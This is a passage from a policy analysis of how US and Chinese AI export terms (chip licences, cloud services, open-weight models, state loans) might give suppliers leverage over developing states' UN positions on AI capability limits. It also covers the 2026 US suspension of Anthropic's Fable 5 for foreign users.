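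American export controls still apply to chips after they are sold. A data centre that buys chips to serve local banks and later turns them over to a Chinese customer may need a licence for the change, even if someone else imported the chips. The United States can also penalise foreign companies for their dealings with China. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for shipping foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei without the required American licence, according to *News and Updates* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

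The United Arab Emirates has obtained much easier terms. In July 2026 the bureau approved its government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. The Emirates had committed to preventing diversion, and it also reaffirmed a promise to match its own AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure, which few developing countries could do.

In the same announcement, the bureau upgraded the Emirates' general export status, citing its military partnership with the United States and its support for American security interests, including the military operation Epic Fury. The bureau tied the chips to a May 2025 cooperation framework, so the announcement does not show that the Emirates received them for supporting the operation. But it does show the US government openly granting a state better export terms because of its foreign policy. Washington could reward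 a helpful vote at the UN in the same way.

Singapore's experience suggests that political support for Washington does not always bring easier access to chips. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and one of the ten states behind the San Francisco Declaration, but in the same month the United States added it to the list of countries that need chip licences. Washington evidently gave more weight to the risk of diversion than to Singapore's support. A government deciding whether to vote as Washington wants would have reason to question what it would get in return.

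American terms also change often. In January 2026 the bureau began to consider licences for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China itself. The seller had to show that the sale would not reduce supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the terms are unstable because export controls deprive American companies of billions of dollars in Chinese sales, and politicians find it difficult to hurt those companies for long. A buyer that makes concessions to get chips therefore cannot be sure of still getting them a year later.

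### The Chinese offer

The Digital Silk Road is the Chinese government's effort to build telecoms networks, data centres and other digital infrastructure abroad. Chinese companies build and run the projects, and state banks often help pay for them.

Price is the most obvious attraction of Chinese packages. The Carnegie Endowment reported in July 2025 that Chinese cloud providers in South-East Asia typically charged 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones. Chinese companies can charge less partly because they receive government grants, credit and tax breaks. They also sell similar products, which leads to price wars among them.

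Chinese companies are also more willing to build in countries that American companies consider unpromising. Many governments want a data centre in their own country but lack the money and engineers to build one. American companies and lenders worry about the initial cost, the shortage of skilled workers and weak demand. In Nigeria, which has more than 19,000 technology start-ups, the large American cloud companies had not built a full-scale data centre by mid-2025, though Amazon had opened a small facility in Lagos. Chinese companies sell complete sets of digital infrastructure, and Chinese banks have often lent to borrowers who were likely to default, though the banks may be growing more cautious as debts mount.

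State banks in China usually lend without demanding economic or political reforms, which appeals strongly to governments used to detailed demands from other lenders. But the Carnegie Endowment adds that the loans may carry implicit conditions about the borrower's foreign policy, without saying what these are or how often they matter. Even a loan with no political expectations can give the lender influence later, because a government that falls behind on its payments needs the lender's patience.

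Open-weight models, the third part of the offer, create the least dependence. Users pay only for the computing power to run them. DeepSeek's models also run on Huawei's chips, so a country could in principle use a Chinese model on Chinese hardware. Alibaba advertises support for 119 languages and dialects in its Qwen3 models, including Bengali, Burmese and Urdu, against 12 for Meta's Llama 4. The Carnegie Endowment is unsure whether the Chinese models are that much better at languages or their makers make bolder claims. Either way, Chinese developers are seeking customers whom American developers have often neglected.

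Chinese models have also become popular with software developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese models' share of use rose from less than 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. OpenRouter's customers are not typical AI users, but they can easily choose between suppliers and often choose Chinese models.

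The Chinese government presents this openness as development aid. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, has told the UN that open-source AI can help the Global South develop. If this earns China votes, it does so through goodwill rather than any threat to cut off access.

Chinese infrastructure makes a country more dependent on its supplier. The Carnegie Endowment expects it to be difficult to replace once built, especially if China requires a new data centre to use Chinese standards. Other companies' equipment might then not work with it, and the country would have to rely on Chinese firms for each expansion.

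### Conditions in force and conditions proposed

Reports on AI exports often mix existing conditions with ideas from think tanks. The table below separates them.

| Condition | Who has to meet it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Get a licence for advanced American chips | Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, among others | In force |
| Get a licence before providing significant computing power to Chinese companies | Data centres worldwide that use advanced American chips | In force |
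| Use no Chinese-owned local partner and no Chinese model within the package | Consortia in the American export programme, and so their customers | In force |
| Prevent diversion and match investments in American infrastructure | United Arab Emirates | Agreed with the United States |
| Protect sensitive technology from countries of concern | Pax Silica signatories | Declared intention |
| Align export-control enforcement with the United States | Countries that want American AI | Recommended |
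| Remove Chinese networking equipment and cut financial ties with American adversaries | Local companies that receive many American chips | Recommended |
| Limit Huawei products in the public sector | Countries that want American AI | Recommended |
| Break with Chinese AI companies to get a chip licence | Buyers of American chips | Forecast |

The Carnegie Endowment, which made these recommendations, also wants buyers to follow security rules for data centres. It advises the United States to limit its demands to technology, because governments would probably refuse broader ones, such as cutting all economic ties with China. Indonesia, for example, prefers the United States as a security partner but has used Huawei to build much of its telecoms network. If Washington insisted that Indonesia remove all its Huawei equipment, Indonesia might well buy its AI from China too.

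CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, also wants to attach national security standards to exports. It would concentrate public money on "swing markets", countries that matter more to the United States than the profits companies can now make there would suggest.

In April, the law firm Simpson Thacher warned in *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) that new chip rules could make buyers break with Chinese AI companies to get a licence. The November rule is narrower. It restricts selling computing power to Chinese companies, but the changes Morrison Foerster lists do not include a ban on buying from them. A Thai company, for example, can apply for American chips while using a Chinese model.

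### Votes and positions on AI limits

The call for proposals does not include a buyer's UN votes or its position on AI limits among the criteria for choosing packages. The bureau's statement on the Emirates and the conditions that the Carnegie Endowment recommends do not mention them either. However, published rules do not show what diplomats ask for in private, and the programme lets companies keep commercial details of their proposals confidential.

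The AI Opportunity Statement, which the United States launched alongside Pax Silica's expansion in June 2026, comes closest to a shared position on AI limits. By August, 35 countries had signed it. In the text that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, the signatories aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and support policies that promote innovation and investment. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

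American diplomats would probably remind a signatory of the statement if it later voted for a strict threshold. But the commitment is vague enough that the signatory could argue that a limit on a handful of dangerous models leaves the rest of the industry free to grow, and that a serious accident would hurt investment more than the limit would. Developing countries that want more AI also have their own reasons to favour growth, and some signatories may have done so before they signed, so a signature does not show that Washington changed anyone's mind.

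The United States has also considered telling countries which groups they may join. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft American letter from August 2026 warning signatories of the Pax Silica declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. Such a warning would make access to an American-led group depend on a government's choices about AI diplomacy, which is close to a condition on its vote. But the letter was a draft, and it concerned membership rather than voting. A country could stay out of the Chinese framework and still vote with China, or against both powers, in the General Assembly.

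The priorities that American experts propose for AI exports would be poorly suited to buying votes at the UN. The Carnegie Endowment recommends concentrating on Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, which are large markets but have only five votes in the General Assembly between them. It says that demanding exclusive use of American technology might leave the United States with smaller partners such as Costa Rica and Uruguay, whose support is useful in the UN but whose economies are far less important. A supplier looking for votes would court small countries first, because their votes count as much as India's and a modest package would mean more to them.

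### The two offers compared

The Chinese prices and loan terms in this comparison come from the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 account, and individual deals may differ.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Usually higher; the export programme promises no discount | In South-East Asia, cloud services typically cost 20–40% less than American ones |
| Financing | Referrals to federal lenders, with no guarantee of a loan | Loans from state banks, which have often accepted risky borrowers |
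| Control after sale | Licence rules follow chips through resale and changes of use; the government can also restrict access to cloud services and closed models | Little over downloaded models; more through cloud services, debt and equipment that is hard to replace |
| Conditions | Many written ones, mostly about keeping technology from China | Usually few written ones on loans; possibly unwritten ones about foreign policy |

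## Do developing states want different AI limits from their suppliers?

Even a supplier with great leverage changes a client's vote only if the client would otherwise have voted differently, and the argument's second premise is that it would. Neither the United States nor China has named a threshold it would accept as an international limit, and the main statements by developing states don't name one either, so we can't test this premise by comparing the threshold each government wants with its supplier's. The comparison has to rest instead on what governments have said about the dangers of AI, who should control it and who should get it.

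### The United States

The US government has consistently opposed global authority over AI. In September 2026, a year after Kratsios's speech to the Security Council, President Trump promised the General Assembly that he would encourage AI and rejected global control of it, as Stan reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026).

Trump used the same speech to rename AI "super intelligence". An executive order applied the name a week later, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. So when Trump declared on 6 November that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", as Previty reported in *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), he may simply have meant AI.

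The closest thing to a domestic American threshold is a category called "covered frontier models". Under an executive order of June 2026, officials decide which models belong to it in a classified process, so a client state that wanted to copy the threshold would have trouble finding out what it is. Developers of these models may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licences, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

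The US government has been more willing to restrict foreigners, as its order to Anthropic that same month showed. American policy therefore limits who may use the strongest models more firmly than what American companies may build.

Trump called AI safety concerns a "hoax" in September, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026), but by late November he sounded less certain about the technology. On 20 November, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said of superintelligence, "It may be too super", and announced that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs discusses these remarks in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) and adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little, so it is unclear what the guardrails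 would cover. If the two countries do settle a limit between themselves, the developing states that depend on their AI will have no vote on it.

### China

China supports rule-making through the UN but is also building its own organisation. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. At home, China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

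Later that month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. The essay warned that AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

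The warning in the Party journal is not yet policy. As jacquesthibs cautions, some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing AI development. Chinese developers are not slowing down either. One of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A strict limit on self-improving AI would therefore hold back Chinese companies, and the essay does not show that Beijing is willing to do that.

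The United States and China disagree most clearly about the UN's role, and they also differ on how freely foreigners may use their models. They may be closer on capability limits than their speeches suggest, because neither has proposed a compulsory international ceiling. A country that runs Chinese models on rented American computers cannot please both suppliers on the UN's role, but it can avoid annoying either by keeping quiet about capability thresholds.

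### What developing states asked for in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, gave developing states their best opportunity so far to say what they want. The General Assembly created it for discussion, with no power to set limits. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

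The Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, issues joint statements with China. In Geneva, Uruguay delivered the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The Group asked for help building institutions and skills, funding for this, practical partnerships and better coordination within the UN. It also called human oversight and safeguards against bias essential, but wanted "concrete support" so that every country could apply these principles.

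The G77 had come closer to a position on limits two months earlier, when it declared in a May statement of the same title that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks." This view conflicts with the voluntary American scheme that Trump signed in June. But the sentence appears in a passage about discrimination, surveillance and manipulation, so "systemic risks" probably did not mean loss of control over advanced AI. The Group did not repeat the sentence in Geneva.

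The May statement also objects to measures that restrict flows of technology, which would include American export controls. On this subject, the G77 wants fewer restrictions than Washington does.

In April the G77 asked for the draft Geneva agenda to include more on financing, the environment, jobs and "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's usual phrase for sanctions that a state imposes without UN approval. It did not ask for a discussion of catastrophic risks, but it may have seen no need to because the agenda already had a session on safe AI.

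Other governments seem to have had similar priorities. The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only type of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. This result combines rich and poor governments, and a government that puts training and equipment first can still want a strict limit.

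The South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, made seven requests in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Most concern money, technology, training and control over national data. The last is for developing countries to help set AI standards, safety approaches and methods of evaluation. This request is for a say in AI limits and does not specify which limits the South Centre's members want.

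African states have also concentrated on development, as their proposed AI fund suggests. At the Paris summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for common efforts to address AI's risks and argued that governance should also give the Global South access to the technology.

### How many have named a threshold

The Geneva session on safe AI was the natural place for a developing state to propose a limit. Of the developing states that spoke in its first half, Brazil took the firmest position, according to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*. Brazil's delegate insisted that humans keep final control over decisions that AI supports or affects, and backed independent audits. Brazil also wanted each state to stay free to write its own rules.

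Brazil's principle limits how people use AI, but not how capable a model can be. A hospital would violate it by letting even a weak model refuse treatment without a doctor's approval, while a laboratory could train the world's most powerful model without violating it.

South Africa warned that AI was advancing much faster than policy and called for better coordination. Costa Rica proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Countries would need something like this to apply a common threshold, since they cannot jointly ban "high-risk" models while each defines high risk differently. Costa Rica had joined the American-led Pax Silica only weeks earlier, so membership did not stop it from proposing common safety rules. But it did not propose a ceiling that Washington would have had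 reason to oppose.

These three countries, the South Centre and the G77 named no threshold in any of their eight statements. Four of the eight came from the G77, whose January statement likewise focuses on financing, training and technology transfer.

Some developing states may still have a threshold in mind. A G77 statement has to satisfy more than 130 governments and China, so it leaves out whatever they cannot agree on. It is also a poor guide to whether members disagree with China, because China is a party to it.

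Nobody in Geneva had to give a figure either. According to the transcript of the opening, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" but did not propose what they should be. France called for independent evaluation of models before release, also without giving a figure. In a later discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants found the Dialogue abstract and high-level.

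### Fear, agreement or no view

The lack of stated thresholds has at least three possible explanations, which differ in what they imply about suppliers.

Developing states may want strict limits but be afraid to ask for them. They would have good reason to want them, because a country with weak cyberdefences could suffer badly from a model that helps attackers and would earn little from selling it. If so, the second premise is true, and a state that felt safe from retaliation would ask for a lower threshold.

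The G77's record gives this explanation little support. Its members publicly complain about sanctions and restrictions on technology and want a central role for the UN, which Washington opposes, so they do not seem too frightened to disagree with the United States. But a joint statement protects the countries behind it. Washington could more easily punish one small country for proposing a limit of 10²⁵ operations on its own than 130 countries for a paragraph that Uruguay read out.

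Alternatively, developing states may already agree with a permissive supplier because they care more about getting AI than about limiting it. Nigeria's refusal to surrender its future to "paranoia" fits this explanation. So does the South Centre's support for open-source AI, because a strict threshold could stop the release of free models that its members hope to build on. In the British and American test with a simulated network attack, the open-weight Kimi K3 would have fallen under a strict limit but not a looser one. A government that relies on such models has reason to prefer the looser limit regardless of its supplier's position.

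But a government can put access first without wanting weak limits. It might agree to restrict the few most dangerous models if its hospitals could keep the ones they use. The G77's view that voluntary measures are not enough also differs from the American approach, at least for discrimination and similar harms.

Most developing states may instead have no settled view of where a threshold should lie. A co-chair told the Geneva session on safe AI that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A strategy is much easier to write than a position on dangerous capabilities. The G77 also pointed out in April that small delegations struggle to attend everything. Botswana and Togo were on the Geneva session's list of speakers, but neither spoke when the chairs called on them.

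A ministry without specialists cannot simply take a figure from the UN's scientific panel on AI either. The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations in its first report because they thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. The ministry might instead turn to the company that installed its systems, or to the government behind that company. The supplier would then be forming the ministry's view rather than suppressing one it already held.

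This last explanation probably fits most developing states best, though the evidence is mostly a lack of statements. Nigeria and some others seem to put access first. Fear has the least evidence behind it, but is also the hardest to detect, since a frightened government would leave little public trace of what it wanted.

Better evidence would come from changing one circumstance at a time and seeing how governments respond. The table lists the expected response under each explanation.

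| Change | If the government is afraid | If it puts access first | If it has no settled view |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can answer in confidence | Names a stricter threshold than in public | Gives the same answer as in public | Gives no answer, or a guess |
| Its supplier guarantees deliveries however it votes | Asks for a stricter threshold | Does not change its position | Does not change its position |
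| The limit comes with guaranteed access to AI, but the supplier still objects | Stays quiet | Accepts a stricter threshold | May sign to get the access |
| Independent experts brief its officials | Changes little | Changes little | Takes a position for the first time |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse because both involve a promise of access. In the second, the supplier promises not to retaliate, which helps only a government that feared retaliation. In the third, the promise is part of the limit, which helps a government that feared the limit would harm its hospitals or start-ups. Recorded votes would also add evidence, especially where governments explain them, as would seeing whether clients follow a supplier that changes its policy.

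### The Manchester Compact

Britain may soon ask governments to respond to a specific AI proposal. It chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He announced this on 30 November 2026, after Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

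The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Almost any government could support this list, because it does not specify when a developer would have to stop. Signatures on it would reveal little about the thresholds governments want. There is also no British law to serve as a model, because the government wants an international agreement before it introduces one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

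The AI Security Institute plans to publish new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If these include measurable tests, Britain could ask each government the same question, such as whether a model that completes the simulated network attack once in ten attempts should need outside approval before release. A yes-or-no answer would reveal more about a government's position on risk than all eight statements do.

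Britain could put the question to developing states before Washington and Beijing announced their own answers, and again afterwards. If American clients moved towards the American answer and Chinese clients towards the Chinese one, that would suggest that suppliers influence their clients. Asking both publicly and in confidence would help to show how. A government that changed only its public answer was probably under pressure, while one that changed both may have been persuaded.

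However, the G20 is a poor sample of client states. Its developing members include India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which have more alternatives than most developing states. Rwanda and Zambia take part only through the African Union, which has one seat for all its members. The G20 also works by consensus, so its final text will not show which members wanted stricter limits. To show that, Britain would have to publish the earlier answers, or at least a count of them.

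Britain is not a neutral questioner either. Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) that Burnham has presented the country as an honest broker, and Chatham House points to its working relations with both powers. But Britain also belongs to Pax Silica, so some governments may give it the same answer they would give Washington. Burnham has also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise. That could help a ministry without specialists form its own view, but the British experts who briefed it might strongly influence that view. Britain could reduce this problem by asking for answers before it sends any advisers, and by putting the same questions to every UN member before the Dialogue meets again in New York.

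## How could a supplier change a client's position?

Suppose a client state wants a stricter AI limit than its supplier does. It may lose chips, loans or models if it votes against the supplier, but voting with the supplier helps to defeat a limit it wants. It will comply if losing the supplier would harm it more than complying would.

Economists call this a *participation constraint*. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) builds its account of economic coercion around this constraint. It defines power as the ability to make a foreign government or firm do something it would not otherwise want to do, and its examples of a great power's possible demands include votes at the UN.

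Suppose, using invented numbers, that the client would give up to $20 million to vote for its own preference, and that losing the supplier's cloud service would cost it $50 million. If the supplier threatens to cut off the service and the client is sure it would do so, the client votes with the supplier. If the client thinks there is only a one-in-four chance of a cutoff, its expected loss is $12.5 million, so it votes as it likes.

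When the threat is certain, the supplier has $30 million of leverage to spare and could ask for something else as well. But each demand uses up some of that leverage. The United States already requires buyers to keep American chips out of Chinese hands. Some buyers lose business as a result, which leaves the United States with less leverage over their votes.

### What makes a country vulnerable

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), after Nazi Germany had used trade to pressure its neighbours. As Clayton and colleagues summarise it, Hirschman traced power to differences in the size and composition of countries' trade. He proposed handing economic sovereignty to an international institution, but that would not help with AI limits if clients' dependence still influenced how they voted there.

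A break in trade hurts both sides, so dependence gives a supplier power only if the client would lose more. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) estimates what each of two countries would lose if their trade stopped today, and uses the difference to measure power. In its estimates, power depends on how much of each country's production relies on trade it cannot replace, and has little to do with trade deficits.

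The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the theory to networks in 2019. They argued that a state can coerce others if it controls a hub they cannot avoid, such as a choke point in the AI stack. The hub can be in another country. The United States has pressured SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, into joining its financial sanctions. Washington may therefore be able to coerce even a client that buys from a non-American company.

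Clayton and colleagues also give a formula for the harm from a cut-off:

loss = β ÷ (σ − 1) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − Ω))

Here Ω is the share of a country's spending that goes on goods the supplier can cut off, and σ measures how easily other goods can replace them. β measures returns to scale and is close to 1 if doubling all inputs nearly doubles output. The result is roughly the share of its consumption the country loses.

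Suppose a country spends 2 per cent of its budget on AI from one supplier. A cut-off would reduce its consumption by about 0.5 per cent if substitutes are easy to find (σ = 5) and by almost 10 per cent if they are hard to find (σ = 1.2). So a country that spends little on AI can still be very vulnerable to losing it. But the formula uses a single σ for all goods, and a chatbot is much easier to replace than an advanced chip.

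Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, tested whether lopsided trade affects diplomacy. They measured one country's power over another by how much more the second relied on the first's exports than the reverse, giving extra weight to goods that are hard to replace. They compared this measure with 19 million events between governments from 2001 to 2021, ranging from offers to negotiate to military threats. When one country's power over another rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), such events increased by 38.4 per cent on average the next year. The effect was stronger for goods with few substitutes.

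This study, which the World Bank cites in its *World Development Report*, is good evidence that governments deal with each other more when one depends on the other. But Liu and Yang acknowledge that they could not assess what these dealings achieved. A client may receive more visits from its supplier's diplomats and still refuse their requests.

A supplier could change a client's position in at least five ways, and each would leave different evidence.

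### An explicit bargain

A supplier can give a client a benefit in exchange for taking a position. In one arms control example that Clayton and colleagues give, the United States offered India access to commercial nuclear technology in exchange for joining efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States wanted tighter limits in that case, and an AI supplier could use the same kind of deal to gain support for a strict threshold.

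Bargains over votes are hard to enforce. A client votes once but needs chips and software updates for years, and American export terms change often, so it may ask for the benefit before it votes. The supplier then has to trust it to vote as promised. If the Assembly adopts the text by consensus, there is no recorded vote for the supplier to check.

The best evidence of a bargain would be a document or a diplomat's account that ties the benefit to the vote. Timing would be weaker evidence, for example if a client changed its position just before it received a loan and changed back when the loan ended. The published terms of AI deals do not mention votes, so any such bargain has been private.

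### A threat to cut access

During the Suez crisis of 1956, Washington threatened to withhold financial support from Britain while speculators were selling the pound. Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal. An AI supplier could similarly warn a client before a vote that the client's chip licences or cloud contracts were at risk.

A supplier's warning that it will cut off a client works only if the client believes it. The supplier might back down, because cutting off a customer costs it sales. But Clayton and colleagues point out that a great power deals with many countries over many years, and may accept a loss in one dispute to make its next threat believable. Making an example of a small client would cost the supplier little revenue.

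Evidence of this route would be a client changing its position after a warning, or a supplier punishing a client for voting against its wishes. Counting punishments would understate how often threats succeed, because a supplier never has to carry out a threat that works.

### Anticipation

A client may also avoid offending its supplier without being asked. For example, an official drafting a proposal for a limit of 10²⁵ operations might remember what happened to another country and delete the figure before anyone outside the ministry sees it. The official may even give up a proposal that the supplier would not have minded.

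If a client softened its position because it feared its supplier, the supplier's records would not show it. The best evidence would be early drafts or confidential answers that were stricter than the published position. Researchers could also check whether clients became quieter after their supplier punished someone else. If fear was the reason, the change should be greatest among clients with the fewest alternative suppliers.

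### Reliance on the supplier's standards and evidence

Political scientists distinguish between influencing one actor's decision (relational power) and setting the rules under which everyone decides (structural power). A supplier gains some structural power when its clients adopt its definitions of risk and its safety tests. If the supplier's test is the only one a ministry has, the ministry's view of a threshold will depend on what that test measures.

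According to Tran, this matters particularly for AI because even the developers of the largest models can't fully explain how they reach their outputs, and companies and governments have reasons to keep the details secret. Regulators therefore rely on audits and certificates, which gives authority to whoever controls them.

A client influenced in this way would use its supplier's terms and cite the supplier's test results, in private as well as in public. The client might change its mind after an independent laboratory ran a different test.

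### Pressure from inside the client

Some people in a client state depend on its AI deals for their livelihoods. They may run a data centre full of American chips, resell a Chinese cloud service or work in a digital ministry whose main project depends on a foreign loan. If they fear losing those deals, they may urge the foreign ministry to soften its position, even if the supplier hasn't complained.

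Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, study when a great power does better by pressing foreign firms and when by pressing their government. Their example is an American attempt to make a small European country give up Huawei equipment. Each firm that drops Huawei considers only its own costs, but its decision also makes the technology less useful to the firms that still have it, which makes them easier to press. The government would take this into account and hold out for more.

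Pressing the government also lets a supplier influence firms over which it has little direct power. The United States may have power over firms that do not use Huawei but little over those that do. By threatening the whole country, it can make the government regulate the firms that use Huawei in order to protect the others from damage.

A company cannot vote at the UN, so by this reasoning a supplier that wanted a country's vote would go to its government. Firms would still matter as lobbyists, but the model does not include lobbying. Evidence of their influence would include company letters or meetings shortly before a country changed its position, and open disagreement between its digital and foreign ministries.

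### Abstention and absence

A client under pressure has other choices besides voting for its own preference or its supplier's, such as abstaining. In the earlier example, it would give up $20 million to vote as it liked. Abstaining would disappoint it less than voting for the supplier's limit, so suppose it would give up only $8 million to avoid abstaining. Facing a one-in-four chance of losing $50 million, an expected loss of $12.5 million, it would refuse to vote with the supplier but would agree to abstain.

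A supplier may only need its clients to abstain on a proposed limit, rather than vote against it. Abstentions do not count towards the majority that an ordinary General Assembly resolution needs. If 60 states support a limit and 40 oppose it, the limit passes. If 25 of the supporters abstain instead, it fails by 35 votes to 40.

Staying away from the vote has the same effect and attracts less attention. It is also harder to interpret, because small delegations miss meetings for lack of staff. An absence would be more suspicious if the delegation had supported an earlier draft and voted on other resolutions the same afternoon.

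When the Assembly decides by consensus, silence helps the text's sponsors instead, so a client could please its supplier by not objecting to a weak limit.

### The Fable 5 cut-off

The US order to Anthropic in June 2026 is the clearest case so far of a government withdrawing AI from foreign users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off only the two models the order named, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

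Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Few customers had access to Mythos, a more advanced version. Most foreign users therefore lost a product they had had for only a few days, rather than one they had built their work around for years.

The government and Anthropic explained the order differently. The order cited national security without details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it saw had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Birchall (2026),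 in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*, suggests that the order may have had more to do with Anthropic itself, which President Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company".

A foreign ministry without its own testers could not judge who was right about the safeguards. To decide whether Fable was too dangerous to allow, it would have had to trust either the supplier's government or the supplier's company.

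The US government restored access to Mythos for some approved organisations in late June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

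None of these conditions applied to foreign governments. Clayton and colleagues define a threat as something the target can avoid by complying, and nothing Kenya or France did could have kept Fable running. The episode shows that Washington can cut access within hours, but not that it would do so to influence a vote. Still, an official who worries about offending Washington now has a real example of a cutoff to consider.

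### Suspensions under sanctions

The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the order as another step towards making cut-offs of foreign services normal. Earlier cut-offs had come through sanctions.

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported that May that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court as a whole. This case is closer to punishment for a vote than the Fable case is, because Washington sanctioned an official over the work of an international institution.

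In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The European Union had sanctioned Nayara, but the United States had not. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Clients of American firms can thus lose access because of an EU decision, though a company in a country as large as India may regain it quickly.

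### Whether cut-offs drive customers away

A supplier that cuts off its customers may lose them and its leverage over them. Politicians in Europe and Canada reacted to the Fable order by calling for more independence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that it would be a mistake not to "build out and diversify", Tom's Hardware reported. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, said the United States might gain leverage in the short term but encourage its allies to depend on it less later.

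Research on trade supports this objection. Liu and Yang studied close elections that changed a country's relations with others. When relations worsened, the other countries adjusted their trade over the following years, mainly by importing less from that country. Clients might do the same with AI, and could start before a supplier threatened them.

But calls for independence have often led to little change. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the order with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which also prompted foreign governments to look for alternatives to American technology. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary at the time of the leaks. Birchall cites figures showing that the EU still relies on foreign countries for more than 80 per cent of its digital products and infrastructure. In a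 survey by the cloud platform CUDO Compute, 43 per cent of respondents said cost and performance outweighed concerns about sovereignty.

Governments are funding alternatives to foreign suppliers. Kerry counts 46 countries that are funding about 135 "sovereign AI" projects. The risk of losing customers gives a supplier good reason not to threaten them often. But many of these projects will take years, so that risk does little to protect a client that is threatened today over an upcoming vote. The risk also protects Europe better than Rwanda, whose business is worth little to American companies.

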